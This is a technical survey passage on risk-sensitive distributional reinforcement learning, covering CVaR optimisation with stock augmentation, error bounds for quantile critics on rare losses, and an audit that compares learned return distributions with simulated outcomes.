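Here b is a target return, and the expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of it. The best b is the α-quantile of the return. Once b is fixed, the agent only has to minimise an average shortfall, and to do that it must track its current state and how far it still is from the target.

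Stock augmentation adds this running total, called the stock, to the state. The stock c starts at −b and changes after each reward r:

c′ = (c + r)/γ

Dividing by γ corrects for discounting, since a gap of 1 today takes a reward of 1/γ to close one step later. At each step the agent picks the action with the highest average of min(c + Z, 0), and so minimises the expected shortfall. An outer search then compares different starting targets.

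In the fallback example, suppose the target is 1 and there is no discounting. An agent that reaches the fallback state has earned nothing, so its stock is still −1. The expected shortfall is 0.2 for A1 and 0.99 for A2, so the agent takes A1. The policy's CVaR is 1 − 0.04/0.1 = 0.6. With a target of 0.01, the agent would take A2 and get 0.01, so the outer search selects a target of 1.

Lim and Malik had proposed a lighter version of this remedy. Their agent tracks the remaining target while it acts, but its critic stores only one return distribution per state and action, regardless of the stock. They proved that this recovers the best policy if that policy is unique and depends only on the state, and if the critic already holds the policy's true return distributions. It is still unknown whether training reaches those distributions from any starting point.

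Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, also gave the critic the stock and worked out which goals an agent can then optimise. In tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the method can optimise the average of any function of the total return, such as the probability of finishing above a threshold or the mean squared distance from a target. With discounting, the goal must also rank return distributions in the same order when all returns are multiplied by the discount factor γ. If a discounted task has no fixed end, the guarantee also requires that any change in the return distribution changes the score by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

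That last condition excludes some natural safety goals. Suppose an agent's goal is to maximise the probability of a return above 0. At each step, it can wait and earn nothing, or take a reward of 1 and finish. Waiting one more step never lowers that probability, so a planner can keep choosing to wait and never collect the reward. Average shortfall does not have this problem, because discounting makes the reward worth less with each delay. CVaR is not the average of a function of the return, so the method can optimise it only through the reformulation with a target.

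### A stock-augmented agent in practice

Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent called DηN by adding the stock as an input to QR-DQN's network and using the stock to choose actions. They tested it for CVaR on a four-by-four grid. A safe corner gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The opposite corner gives 3, but each cell next to it gives −2 with probability one half. They trained the agent 30 times and ran each trained agent for 200 episodes at several risk levels. At low levels the agent went to the safe corner, and as the level rose it went to the risky corner more often.

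A single trained network produced all these behaviours, because changing the risk level changes only the starting stock. However, bad luck had mild consequences in this task. An unlucky agent that goes directly to the risky corner still ends with about 1, roughly what it would get at the safe corner. The experiment shows that the agent responds to a stated risk level, but it provides little evidence about avoiding disasters.

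Some episodes ended with a return of 0, which is a poor result at any risk level. The paper attributes this to errors in the estimated distributions. If the agent wrongly predicts that every action will meet the target, all actions look equally good and it moves at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ makes its negative stock more negative, until no future reward can offset it.

Estimation errors also made the agent overcautious in another grid task, where it had to finish quickly while keeping its total reward above a limit. Under the loosest limit, the best route took three steps. The agent averaged 3.4 steps when the penalty for breaking the limit had a weight of 50, and 6.0 when the weight was 500. The change should barely have affected an agent with accurate estimates. The authors suggest that the larger weight magnified small errors in the predicted shortfall. Raising a penalty to make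 an agent safer may therefore make it avoid risks that exist only because of errors in its estimates.

The agent must learn what to do at many different stocks, so on the grids the researchers started each training episode with a random stock. This was not enough for the Atari game Pong, where the agent's goal was to finish with a particular score, so they also relabelled recorded play with other stocks. This is valid because the stock does not affect how the ball moves. The agent's average score then came within about 0.25 of every target from −4 to 2, but it reached only 2.26 when the target was 4. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few high-scoring games.

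### Spreading the reward over the episode

In Bäuerle and Ott's original method, the agent receives no signal until the end of the episode, when it learns its shortfall. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can prevent learning entirely in tasks with no fixed end. Each update only copies discounted values back from later states, so if the agent's table of values starts at zero, as is common, it stays at zero. The original proof avoids this by restricting the starting estimates to a narrow class of unbounded functions, which is hard to enforce with a neural network.

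Their solution replaces each reward r, received when the stock is c, with:

min(c + r, 0) − min(c, 0)

Rewards and losses now count only by how much they change the shortfall from the target. In the earlier example with the random opening reward, the best target is 10. After an opening loss of 30, the stock is −40. Neither action can close that gap, so A and B are worth their ordinary means of 10 and 10.4, and the agent takes B. After an opening reward of 0, the stock is −10. A is worth 10, but B's reward of 12 counts as only 10, so B is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 and the agent takes A.

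The new update is provably a contraction on all bounded functions, with the correct values as its only fixed point. The stock can also be confined to a bounded range without losing the best policy, so a table with a grid of stock values can approximate it. One training run covers every risk level. Ávila Pires and colleagues give a general formula for rewards of this kind. For CVaR, the formula reduces to the same expression.

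With the stock and the modified rewards, an agent that learns only averages can optimise static CVaR, which complicates the case for distributional agents. The CVaR-greedy agent lacks memory of past rewards, and a fuller description of future returns cannot replace that memory.

### Tracking the risk level instead

Another group of methods tracks a changing risk level instead of past rewards. In the example with the random opening reward, a starting level of 0.1 becomes 1 after the loss of 30, because all those episodes fall in the worst tenth. It rises to about 0.14 after a reward of 0 and falls to 0 after a gain of 40. These levels average 0.1 when weighted by probability. According to the dual decomposition of CVaR, the CVaR of a fixed policy is the lowest value obtainable by dividing the starting level among the next states in this way.

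Chow and colleagues turned the decomposition into a planning algorithm in 2015. It was appealing because risk levels always lie between 0 and 1, whereas stocks can be very large, and because one policy might serve every starting level. Many methods built on it before Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that it returns a suboptimal policy on some tasks. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains the failure by examining how the algorithm evaluates a policy. It proves that the algorithm's estimate is never below the policy's true static CVaR and can be above it, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

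For example, suppose a coin toss leads either to a certain 1 or to a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 10 or −6 with equal probability. At level 0.5, the agent's best choice is the certain 0, so the worst half of its episodes all return 0. To find that worst half, the algorithm would have to assign a level of 1 to the choice state. But at level 1 its policy would take the gamble, which has a mean of 2. The calculation therefore omits the case where the whole worst half returns 0, and the algorithm reports a CVaR of 0.2 instead of the true value of 0.

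Godbout and Durand also proved that a single policy based on the state and the tracked level cannot always be optimal for every starting level. In their example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with a tracked level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level. A stock-augmented agent does not need separate policies, because the starting level affects only the initial stock, and the best action for a given state and stock is the same for every starting level.

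### Preferences that CVaR cannot express

CVaR at level 0.1 treats two policies as equal if they have the same worst tenth, even if one does far better the rest of the time. Optimising it can also slow training, because an agent that learns only from its worst episodes may overlook successful strategies. Spectral risk measures are more flexible. They average the quantiles of the return using weights that never increase from the worst outcome to the best, which is equivalent to a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. A designer can, for example, give half the weight to the mean and half to CVaR at 0.1. Action B then scores 0.5 × 10.4 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.2, while A scores 10. Any weight above about 3% on the CVaR makes the agent choose A.

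*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) introduced QR-SRM, an algorithm for these measures. Its state includes the discounted reward so far and the current discount. It scores returns with a utility function that penalises shortfalls below several quantiles at once. The algorithm finds a good policy for that utility, uses the policy's return distribution at the start state to update the utility, and repeats. The update needs the quantiles, so a distributional critic is useful here. The guarantee is weaker than for CVaR. Each round can only improve the objective, but the process may stop short of the best policy. To be sure of finding the best policy, the algorithm would have to search over every quantile, which Moghimi and Ku consider impractical.

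QR-SRM had mixed results against agents that apply CVaR at each step. In a simulated trading task at level 0.5, QR-SRM had a CVaR of 0.27 and the step-by-step agent 0.14. At level 0.2, the step-by-step agent did slightly better, at −0.17 against −0.21, though its mean return was lower. In a lunar landing simulation with wind, QR-SRM trained for CVaR at 0.2 scored −13.5 on that measure and the step-by-step agent −18.8. A version of QR-SRM that also gave half the weight to the mean did better than both, at −2.9. But the standard deviations across training runs were between 14 and 32, so the landing results cannot establish a ranking. Lim and Malik proved that step-by-step choice can fail, but these results suggest that it reduces performance only slightly in some tasks.

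### How discounting changes risk

Discounting can change an agent's attitude to risk even if the designer keeps the risk measure fixed. Under exponential utility, scaling down a gamble makes the agent less averse to it. At γ = 0.9, the return that remains after ten steps is scaled to 35% of its value, so a λ of −0.1 has the same effect on it as −0.035 would without discounting. The exponential Bellman equation therefore does not hold with a constant λ. An earlier method restores it by adjusting λ at every step, which makes the policy depend on time.

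Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, illustrated the effect with a grid containing six targets at increasing distances. Each target pays one of two equally likely amounts, except the fourth, which pays a certain 20. The authors compared ordinary exponential discounting at γ = 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward after t steps by 1 + t. Hyperbolic discounting is steeper at first and flatter later, and researchers often use it to describe impatience in people and animals. The best targets, with their possible payoffs, were:

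| Preference | Exponential discounting | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2nd (70 or 0) | 1st (40 or 0) |
| Exponential utility, λ = −0.5 | 3rd (40 or 10) | 5th (70 or 20) |
| Exponential utility, λ = −1.5 | 4th (20) | 6th (40 or 30) |

Hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose more distant ones. A designer who chooses the discount only to make training stable may therefore also change the agent's risk preference.

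Stock augmentation can be extended to any discount function that never increases. The stock update then divides by the ratio between successive discounts instead of γ, and the policy also takes the time step as an input. This extension handles preferences that ordinary stock augmentation cannot handle under discounting, including exponential utility and trade-offs between mean and variance, but it requires a known final step. In tasks with no fixed end, agents with smooth utility functions become almost risk-neutral about the distant future. A proposed policy for these tasks follows the stated preference up to a planning horizon and maximises the mean after that.

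CVaR avoids the change in attitude, because shrinking every return by the same factor shrinks the CVaR by that factor too. But discounting still gives late disasters little weight. Ávila Pires and colleagues had to shorten their Pong games to 25 seconds because, at γ = 0.997 and 15 actions a second, a point after one minute would count for only 7% of its value. The penalty for a crash after one minute would shrink by the same factor, so an agent could optimise the static CVaR of its discounted return perfectly and still do little to prevent late crashes.

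### What a designer has to add

A statement such as "CVaR at level 0.1" is incomplete until the designer specifies whether it applies to the episode or to each step, and how much later rewards count. The preference then determines what the agent needs:

| Preference | What the agent needs | Can a critic that learns one number per action do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Nothing extra | Yes |
| Exponential utility, no discounting | The exponential Bellman update | Yes |
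| Dynamic CVaR | CVaR inside every update | Yes, given the probabilities of the next states and rewards |
| Static CVaR | Stock and a search for the starting target | Yes, with modified rewards |
| Static spectral risk | Reward so far, current discount and a utility fitted to the start state | Only with a separate search for the utility |
| Mean–variance trade-off with discounting | Stock, time step and a known final step | Not for the method of Moghimi and colleagues, which learns distributions |

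Static CVaR is the natural choice for most safety purposes because it describes the worst episodes that people will actually see. A designer who starts from QR-DQN would add the stock as an input to the network, train across a wide range of stocks, and replace the CVaR-greedy rule with the one that minimises expected shortfall. A distributional critic is not essential, but it lets the designer estimate the CVaR for each possible starting target, and so choose a target for any risk level without retraining. That choice relies on the lower tail of the learned distribution, where data are scarcest and estimation errors can be large.

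## Theory: how accurately rare bad outcomes can be learned

A risk measure can help an agent avoid a disaster only if the critic's return distribution includes that disaster. Even with unlimited data and perfect training, the distribution can omit rare losses or give them the wrong size or probability.

### A rare loss in one step

Suppose an action pays 1 with probability 0.995 and −1,000 with probability 0.005, while refusing pays 0. The action's mean is 0.995 − 5 = −4.005, so even an agent that is indifferent to risk should refuse. Perfectly trained critics would store the following values for the action:

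| Critic | Mean | CVaR at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | −4.005 | −499.5 |
| QR-DQN, 51 quantiles | 1 | 1 |
| QR-DQN, 101 quantiles | −8.9 | −990 |
| QR-DQN, 200 quantiles | −4.005 | −499.5 |
| C51, range −10 to 10 | 0.945 | −4.6 |
| C51, range −1,000 to 1,000 | −4.005 | −500 |
| Scalar critic | −4.005 | None |

With 51 quantiles, the lowest level is 1/102, or about 0.98%. The loss occupies only the lowest 0.5% of outcomes, so every quantile equals 1, and the agent takes the action whether it maximises the mean or CVaR at any level. With 101 quantiles, one quantile equals −1,000, but its weight is almost 1%, so the critic nearly doubles the probability of the loss. With 200 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.25% and the next is 0.75%, so exactly one quantile equals −1,000. Its weight of 1/200 matches the true probability, which makes the mean exact. Adding quantiles can therefore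 turn an underestimate of the risk into an overestimate before the error disappears.

C51 with a range of −10 to 10 records the loss as −10, which gives a mean of 0.995 − 0.05 = 0.945. A wider range corrects the mean but places the atoms 40 apart, so the critic represents a guaranteed payoff of 1 as a 2.5% chance of 40 and a 97.5% chance of 0. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, note that designers usually choose wide ranges, which tends to make C51 overestimate variance.

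The scalar critic makes the right choice here. It does better than a distributional critic when a loss is too rare or too large for the distributional critic to store, but still large enough to determine which action has the higher mean. If the loss were 100, the mean would be 0.495 and the scalar agent would accept the gamble, as it does with action B.

### What the quantile loss ignores

The quantile regression loss for an estimate θ at level τ is:

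L(θ) = E[w × |Z − θ|], with w = τ if Z ≥ θ, and w = 1 − τ if Z < θ

For the lowest of 51 quantiles, an estimate of 1 has an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.990 × 1,001, or about 4.96, and an estimate of −1,000 has one of 0.995 × 0.0098 × 1,001, or about 9.76. Training settles on 1 because its loss is lower. Both losses are proportional to the gap of 1,001 between the two estimates, so a disaster a thousand times larger would not change which is lower. The smoothed loss that agents often use makes little difference. With a smoothing threshold of 1, the critic's mean is about 0.98 instead of 1.

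The 200-quantile critic can represent the loss, but it may take a very long time to learn it. Under the quantile update rule, the estimate at the 0.25% level falls by an average of 0.0025 times the step size per trial. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate takes about four million trials, including about 20,000 losses, to move from 1 to −1,000. Training a neural network rescales these steps, so the count would differ, but the size of a large error would still have little influence on the update.

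A scalar critic that averages all its outcomes ranks the action below refusal as soon as it records one loss in its first 1,000 trials, which has a 95% chance of happening within 600 trials. This sensitivity to single losses also makes scalar estimates noisy, which is why quantile critics estimated means better in some of the random environments described earlier.

### Statistics that an agent cannot update from themselves

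Bootstrapping adds another source of error. A set of statistics is Bellman-closed if an agent can compute them in one state from the rewards, the transition probabilities and the same statistics in the next states. The mean is Bellman-closed. So are the mean and second moment together, because (R + γZ′)² expands to R² + 2γRZ′ + γ²Z′², whose average requires only the first two moments of the later return Z′.

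Few other statistics have this property. Marthe and colleagues summarise earlier results for statistics that are averages of a function of the return. With discounting, the only Bellman-closed sets of these statistics consist of moments up to some order. Without discounting, the function being averaged can also include an exponential factor. Neither quantiles nor CVaR is known to belong to any Bellman-closed set.

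Quantile critics work around this by treating their stored values as if they were the whole distribution. Each update then discards some information, and later updates build on what is left. Suppose the agent must take the risky action 20 times in a row, with undiscounted returns. The chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. If a critic fitted 51 quantiles directly to the returns of complete episodes, five of them would show a loss.

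A bootstrapped critic with 51 quantiles would show no risk of loss, even though nearly one episode in ten includes a loss of 1,000. At the last step, the loss has a probability of 0.5%, which is below the lowest quantile level, so the stored quantiles all equal 1. One step earlier, the target combines those quantiles with a new 0.5% chance of loss, which is again too rare to store. The same thing happens at every earlier step, so all 51 quantiles in the first state equal 20. Training on complete returns avoids this error, but the agent must wait until each episode ends, and its estimates are usually noisier.

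### What quantile learning converges to

Rowland and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the estimates of quantile temporal-difference learning, the tabular form of this method, converge with probability 1 to a set of fixed points. The result holds even if rewards have infinite variance, provided their means are finite. At a fixed point, applying the exact distributional Bellman update and then keeping only the chosen quantiles leaves the estimates unchanged. There may be more than one fixed point, and the estimates there can differ from the true quantiles.

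The one-step gamble has many fixed points if the critic stores exactly 100 quantiles. The lowest level is then 0.5%, the same as the probability of the loss, so any value between −1,000 and 1 is a valid quantile at that level. Upward and downward steps balance on average everywhere in this interval, so the estimate can drift within it. The critic's mean can be anywhere from −9.01 to 1, so whether the agent accepts the gamble depends on where the estimate is.

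Rowland and colleagues also bound the distance between any fixed point and the truth. If V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest possible returns and m is the number of quantiles, the average gap between learned and true quantiles is at most:

(V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ))

With rewards between −1,000 and 1 and γ = 0.99, possible returns span a range of 100,100. The bound is 25,025 for 200 quantiles, and reducing it to 1 would take about five million. This bound assumes the worst case, in which every step adds new randomness. If everything is deterministic after the first k steps, the factor 1/(1 − γ) shrinks to (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which is 1 instead of 100 when k = 1. Rowland and colleagues therefore suggest quantile critics for nearly deterministic environments, where C51 would keep spreading out its probabilities.

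This bound limits only the average gap, not the error in each quantile. In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves at random between a state with a reward of 2 and a state with a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. The return would be 20 only if the agent stayed in the first state forever, which has probability zero. Yet the highest learned quantile is 20 however many quantiles the critic stores, because it bootstraps from itself: 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. With two quantiles, half the learned probability is on this return, and the error also distorts the other quantile. With 100 quantiles, only one remains at 20 and the rest of the distribution is accurate.

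Reversing the signs of the rewards moves the problem to the lower tail. The lowest quantile would then stay at −20. With 100 quantiles, CVaR at 0.01 depends only on that quantile, so the agent would be avoiding an outcome that cannot happen.

### From quantile errors to CVaR errors

Marthe and colleagues bound the error in CVaR itself for tasks with H steps and no discounting. If each reward lies in an interval of width Δ and the critic stores N quantiles, the error is at most:

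L × H² × Δ / (2N), with L = 1/α for CVaR at level α

The factor 1/α appears because errors in the lower tail can be 1/α times as large as their contribution to the overall average. One factor of H comes from the range of the return, and the other comes from the number of times the critic discards information.

One test of the bound used 1,000 quantiles on a chain of 70 steps, each giving a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. At α = 0.1, the bound on the error is 10 × 4,900 / 2,000 = 24.5. The return ranges from 0 to 70 and its true CVaR is about 28, so any estimate from about 3 to 52 would satisfy the bound. For the bound to guarantee an error of at most 1, the critic would need 24,500 quantiles.

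The measured CVaR errors were several times smaller than the bound. Marthe and colleagues rescaled the bound by a factor of 5 to plot the two together, and found that both grew with the square of the horizon. For the average gap between quantiles, the bound was only about twice the measured error. But the coin-toss chain has no rare events, and the CVaR bound is much closer to the actual error in the one-step gamble. With 51 quantiles, the bound at α = 0.1 is 10 × 1,001 / 102, or about 98. The actual error is 50, because the true CVaR is −49 and the critic's value is 1. A designer who relied on the small errors in the coin-toss chain could therefore seriously underestimate the error for a rare disaster.

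### Too few examples in the tail

Real agents also have limited data. Kuang and colleagues divide the error in an agent's estimated mean into three parts. The first comes from storing a limited number of quantiles, and vanishes as that number grows. The second comes from training that does not fit the targets exactly, and the third from using a sample of recorded transitions instead of the true probabilities. Adding quantiles does not eliminate the last two. They attribute much of this remaining error to unstable estimates in the tails, where data are sparse.

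In their example, an agent chooses between two actions whose rewards follow exponential distributions with means of 1.2 and 1. The quantile critic underestimated the better action and overestimated the worse one, so the agent chose the worse one. To fix this, they estimate the mean from the quantiles using an expansion from classical statistics, which reduces the estimate's variance. This can help the agent rank actions by their means, but it does not supply the missing tail data.

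The standard error of a quantile estimated from n independent returns is approximately √(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f, where τ is the quantile level and f is the probability density at that quantile. For a normal distribution, the error at the 0.1% quantile is about 7.5 times the error at the median, so estimating it equally accurately takes about 56 times as much data. When the loss is a single event, as in the one-step gamble, accuracy depends on the number of losses observed. Estimating a probability of 0.5% to within about a fifth takes around 20,000 trials, including about 100 losses, which are real losses if the trials happen in the real world.

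*Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) examines how the number of quantiles affects the data required. It assumes that the agent can sample every action in every state n times. The agent builds a model from these samples and computes the fixed point for m quantiles. Apart from logarithmic factors, the largest error in any quantile is at most proportional to √(m/n), so keeping the same guarantee with four times as many quantiles requires four times the data.

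They also derived confidence intervals and tested them in a two-state task with 20, 50 or 100 quantiles. The nominal 95% intervals contained the correct value in 83% to 86% of 1,000 repetitions with 10 samples per state, and in 93% to 95% with 100 samples. However, they estimated the average of a smooth function of the return, which is easier to estimate than an extreme quantile. The intervals also describe how far the estimate may be from the fixed point, not from the true return distribution, so a narrow interval would be falsely reassuring if the fixed point omits a disaster.

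Cheng and colleagues also bound this remaining distance. For the worst quantile, it is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the true return's quantiles over any range of levels 1/(2m) wide. This bound shrinks to zero as m grows if possible returns vary continuously, which their assumptions about rewards ensure. In the one-step gamble, the quantiles jump from −1,000 to 1 at the 0.5% level, so the largest change is 1,001 for every m and increasing m does not improve the bound.

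Cheng and Zhang (2026) showed in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that estimating more quantiles sometimes doesn't increase the error. If the reward density stays above a fixed minimum all the way to the worst possible reward, the error in even the lowest quantile shrinks as 1/√n, regardless of the number of quantiles m. If the density falls to zero at the extremes, the root-mean-square error across all levels still shrinks at that rate, but the guarantee for the worst level returns to √(m/n).

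No estimator can avoid this problem in every task. Cheng and Zhang constructed a two-state task in which the variance of the best possible estimate of the lowest quantile grows almost in proportion to m, for certain increasing values of m. Physical hazards may often resemble this task, since the most severe accidents tend to be the rarest. Adding quantiles to capture those accidents may then make the estimates less reliable where accuracy matters most. Both papers assume a fixed policy, a table of states and unrestricted access to samples, so their guarantees don't cover agents that explore with neural networks.

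### Quantiles that cross and distributions that collapse

A network that outputs each quantile separately can put them in the wrong order. If the outputs are −2 at 5% and −6 at 15%, a CVaR calculation that uses only levels below 10% gives −2 and misses the lower value. Kuang and colleagues describe several earlier fixes. Zhou and colleagues designed networks that force the quantiles into order, but the estimates can still be systematically too high or too low. Luo and colleagues used smooth curves that can only increase, which requires a lot of computation. Quantiles in the correct order can still be inaccurate, as with the 51 quantiles that all equal 1 in the one-step gamble.

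A distribution can also lose its spread during bootstrapping. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* with a chain of four states. The only reward comes at the end and is drawn from one of two bell curves, centred on −2 and 2. At the first state, IQN's learned distribution had lost part of its spread, although nothing along the chain reduces the uncertainty about the reward. The paper attributes such collapse partly to quantiles not being Bellman-closed and partly to the usual smoothed loss, the quantile Huber loss. This loss no longer estimates exact quantiles because it squares errors below a threshold, which pulls estimates towards the mean.

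A simpler chain shows the effect of the smoothing. Suppose the final payoff is 1 or −1 with equal probability, without discounting, and the critic stores quantiles at levels 0.25 and 0.75. With the exact quantile loss, these quantiles are −1 and 1 in every state. With a smoothing threshold of 1, they shrink to about −0.67 and 0.67 in the last state, −0.33 and 0.33 one step earlier, and −0.17 and 0.17 two steps earlier. The mean is still correct, so the smoothing doesn't affect an agent that maximizes the mean. But the estimated CVaR at 0.5 rises from −1 to −0.17 in the earliest of these states, so a cautious agent would miss most of the risk.

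Zhang and colleagues counter the collapse by adding a correction to each target. Its simplest form is ε(2τ − 1), where ε sets the strength. At ε = 0.1, it lowers the 5% quantile by 0.09 and raises the 95% quantile by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. They derive the correction by minimizing the quantile loss under the worst target distribution within a distance ε of the observed one. In their experiments, the corrected method outperformed other quantile methods in risk-sensitive navigation and Atari games.

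The correction widens the distribution whether or not the environment is random. If ε stayed fixed, the added spread would build up over steps, so a long but completely safe route would look riskier than a short one. Zhang and colleagues limit this by reducing ε during training. The correction also cannot restore a large loss that is already missing from the targets.

### Hazards that never appear in the data

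A hazard that occurs on average once in 1,000 episodes has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never appearing in 1,000 episodes. If it doesn't appear, a critic can fit its data perfectly and still show no risk, as with the ten trials of action B. After 1,000 episodes without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the return is 1 for a safe episode and −1,000 for an accident, a rate of 0.3% gives a mean return of about −2. A record of 1,000 safe episodes therefore isn't enough to establish that the action is worth taking.

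One reply is extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from bad outcomes to worse ones. A theorem from the 1970s, due to Balkema, de Haan and Pickands, states that for a wide class of distributions, losses beyond a high threshold u approximately follow a single family of curves:

P(loss > u + y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excess losses and ξ determines how slowly their probabilities fall as the losses grow. A designer could fit these two numbers to the worst returns from complete episodes and use the fitted curve in place of the critic's lowest quantiles. This estimates the far tail from every loss beyond the threshold, not just from the one or two worst episodes.

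The result is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 5% of episodes have losses above 10, and the fit gives σ = 5 and ξ = 0.3. The estimated average loss in the worst 0.1% of episodes is then about 70. But 1,000 episodes contain only about 50 losses above 10, so the standard error in ξ is about 0.18. Lowering or raising ξ by that amount, with σ held fixed, changes the estimate to about 44 or 131. Bootstrapped targets would add more error if they had already lost part of the tail, so the fit should use returns the agent actually obtained.

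Extrapolation also assumes that the unseen disaster is a more extreme version of the losses already in the data. That may be reasonable for gusts of wind or falls in price. It fails in the one-step gamble, where every return is exactly 1 until the first loss of 1,000, so there is no trend to extend. Information about such a hazard has to come from outside the agent's experience. For example, a designer who knows about the loss can make it happen in half of all simulated trials, then give each loss a weight of 0.01 and each ordinary outcome a weight of 1.99 to recover the true probabilities. The agent can then learn from thousands of simulated losses without causing real harm, but only if the designer has thought of the hazard and can estimate its frequency well.

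## Audits: learned distributions checked against measured outcomes

In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted*, Prasad (2026) checked the return distributions learned by 33 agents by restarting a simulator thousands of times from saved states and measuring the returns. The audit focused on states where the learned distributions could lead a cautious agent to choose differently from one that picks the action with the highest mean return. Most of the largest risk differences the critics had learned did not exist in the games.

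### Finding the states where risk could change the choice

Some errors in a return distribution are harmless. If a critic lowers every quantile of every action by the same amount, no ranking changes. Prasad therefore compared the two actions with the highest estimated means in each state, using a statistic called the excess Wasserstein gap:

Δ = W₁(Z(s,a₁), Z(s,a₂)) − |Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂)|

W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance between matching quantiles of two distributions. Actions A and B from the earlier examples differ by 30 over the lowest 5% of quantiles and by 2 over the rest, so W₁ is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.4. Their means differ by 0.4, which is 3.0 less than W₁.

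If B returned 11 instead of −20 in its bad cases, it would be better than A at every quantile. All the quantile differences would have the same sign, so their average size would equal the difference in means and the gap would be zero. The gap is positive only when each action is better at some quantiles, and only then can sensible risk measures disagree about which action to take. A large gap in the learned distributions therefore implies that the two actions trade off risk, and the simulator can show whether they do.

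### Testing a claim

Prasad trained the agents on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games with some random events. Each game had five QR-DQN agents with 51 quantiles each, three C51 agents and three IQN agents. For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 different states from play, ranked them by learned gap and picked 49 from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. From each of these states, Prasad ran 2,000 rollouts for each of the two actions, forcing that action first and then letting the agent play greedily.

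The audit refuted a claim if the learned gap exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the measured gap across resamples of the rollouts. It confirmed a claim if the measured gap was larger than chance would produce. To estimate how large a gap chance would produce, Prasad split the rollouts of a single action into two halves and measured the gap between them, which would be zero with unlimited data. The resulting threshold was typically 0.07. A standard correction for multiple tests limited the expected share of false findings to 10%.

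Two earlier versions of the audit had opposite errors. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every rollout replayed the same future and all learned risk looked false. The second used 200 rollouts and a fixed threshold of 0.05, and it counted two-thirds of the claims as confirmed. At that sample size, noise alone produced an average gap of about 0.07, above the threshold, in one Breakout state that Prasad examined.

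### Invented risk in small games

The audit refuted most of the claims in the top 2% of the ranking:

| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

In the rest of the ranking, the audit refuted between 5% and 20% of the claims. It confirmed none of the claims in the 1,617 states, and the average correlation between learned and measured gaps was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every algorithm and game.

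Some of the refuted claims came from Breakout states where the agent had already lost the ball. All 2,000 rollouts gave the same return, yet the critic had learned two wide, crossing distributions with a gap of up to 0.44. These states accounted for a fifth of the top QR-DQN claims in Breakout. The audit still refuted 80% of the top QR-DQN claims in Breakout states where the agent's observation largely determined the distribution of outcomes, so hidden information does not explain the false claims.

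Prasad also shuffled the QR-DQN claims among each agent's audited states and repeated the tests. The audit refuted 81% of the top claims after shuffling and 79% before, so the critics did no better than chance at placing their largest claims. This check and the correlations are weaker evidence against the critics than they seem, because if a game has almost no real trade-offs, the measured gaps are mostly noise. Even a good critic's learned gaps would not correlate with that noise, and a false claim moved to another state would usually still be false. The size of the claims is stronger evidence, since an accurate critic would have learned gaps near zero.

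More training did not reduce the share of top claims that the audit refuted in Breakout. It was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after three million, while the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 agents, the score was unrelated to the share of refuted claims. The false claims also varied from agent to agent. When Prasad checked a top claim in the other four QR-DQN agents trained on the same game, their gap was typically 3.8% as large as in the first agent.

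The audit tested two pretrained QR-DQN agents on full Atari games. It refuted all 14 top claims in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest, where the learned gaps were barely larger than the noise. Both agents had trained in deterministic versions of the games, so chance in the environment could not have caused any spread they learned. The test therefore measures how much false risk a large network can learn, but not how such a network would handle a game with real randomness.

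### A control with known gambles

An audit might confirm nothing because it can't detect real risk. To rule this out, Prasad built a ten-step corridor in which the agent chooses at each step between a certain reward of 0.5 and a fair coin toss that gives 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g. The agent could see g, the size of the gamble, which varied from 0 to 2. The two choices have the same mean, so the true gap is g.

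With QR-DQN critics in this corridor, the audit confirmed 143 of 147 claims (97%). The other four claims were about states with no gamble. The correlation between learned and measured gaps was 0.92. Choosing by the critic's CVaR picked the safer action in at least 99% of the states where the two actions differed in risk. In a version with gamble sizes between 0.05 and 0.4, the audit confirmed at least 96% of claims at every size, and the correlation was 0.89.

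The control shows that the audit can detect small risks and that these networks can learn risk that is present. But the test is easy because the observation includes the size of each gamble and the coin toss settles it immediately. In most tasks, risk depends on events over many steps. Prasad suspects that the false predictions come from bootstrapping towards a changing policy with a neural network, which all three algorithms do. The agents in the corridor did this too, however, so it alone does not cause large errors in every task.

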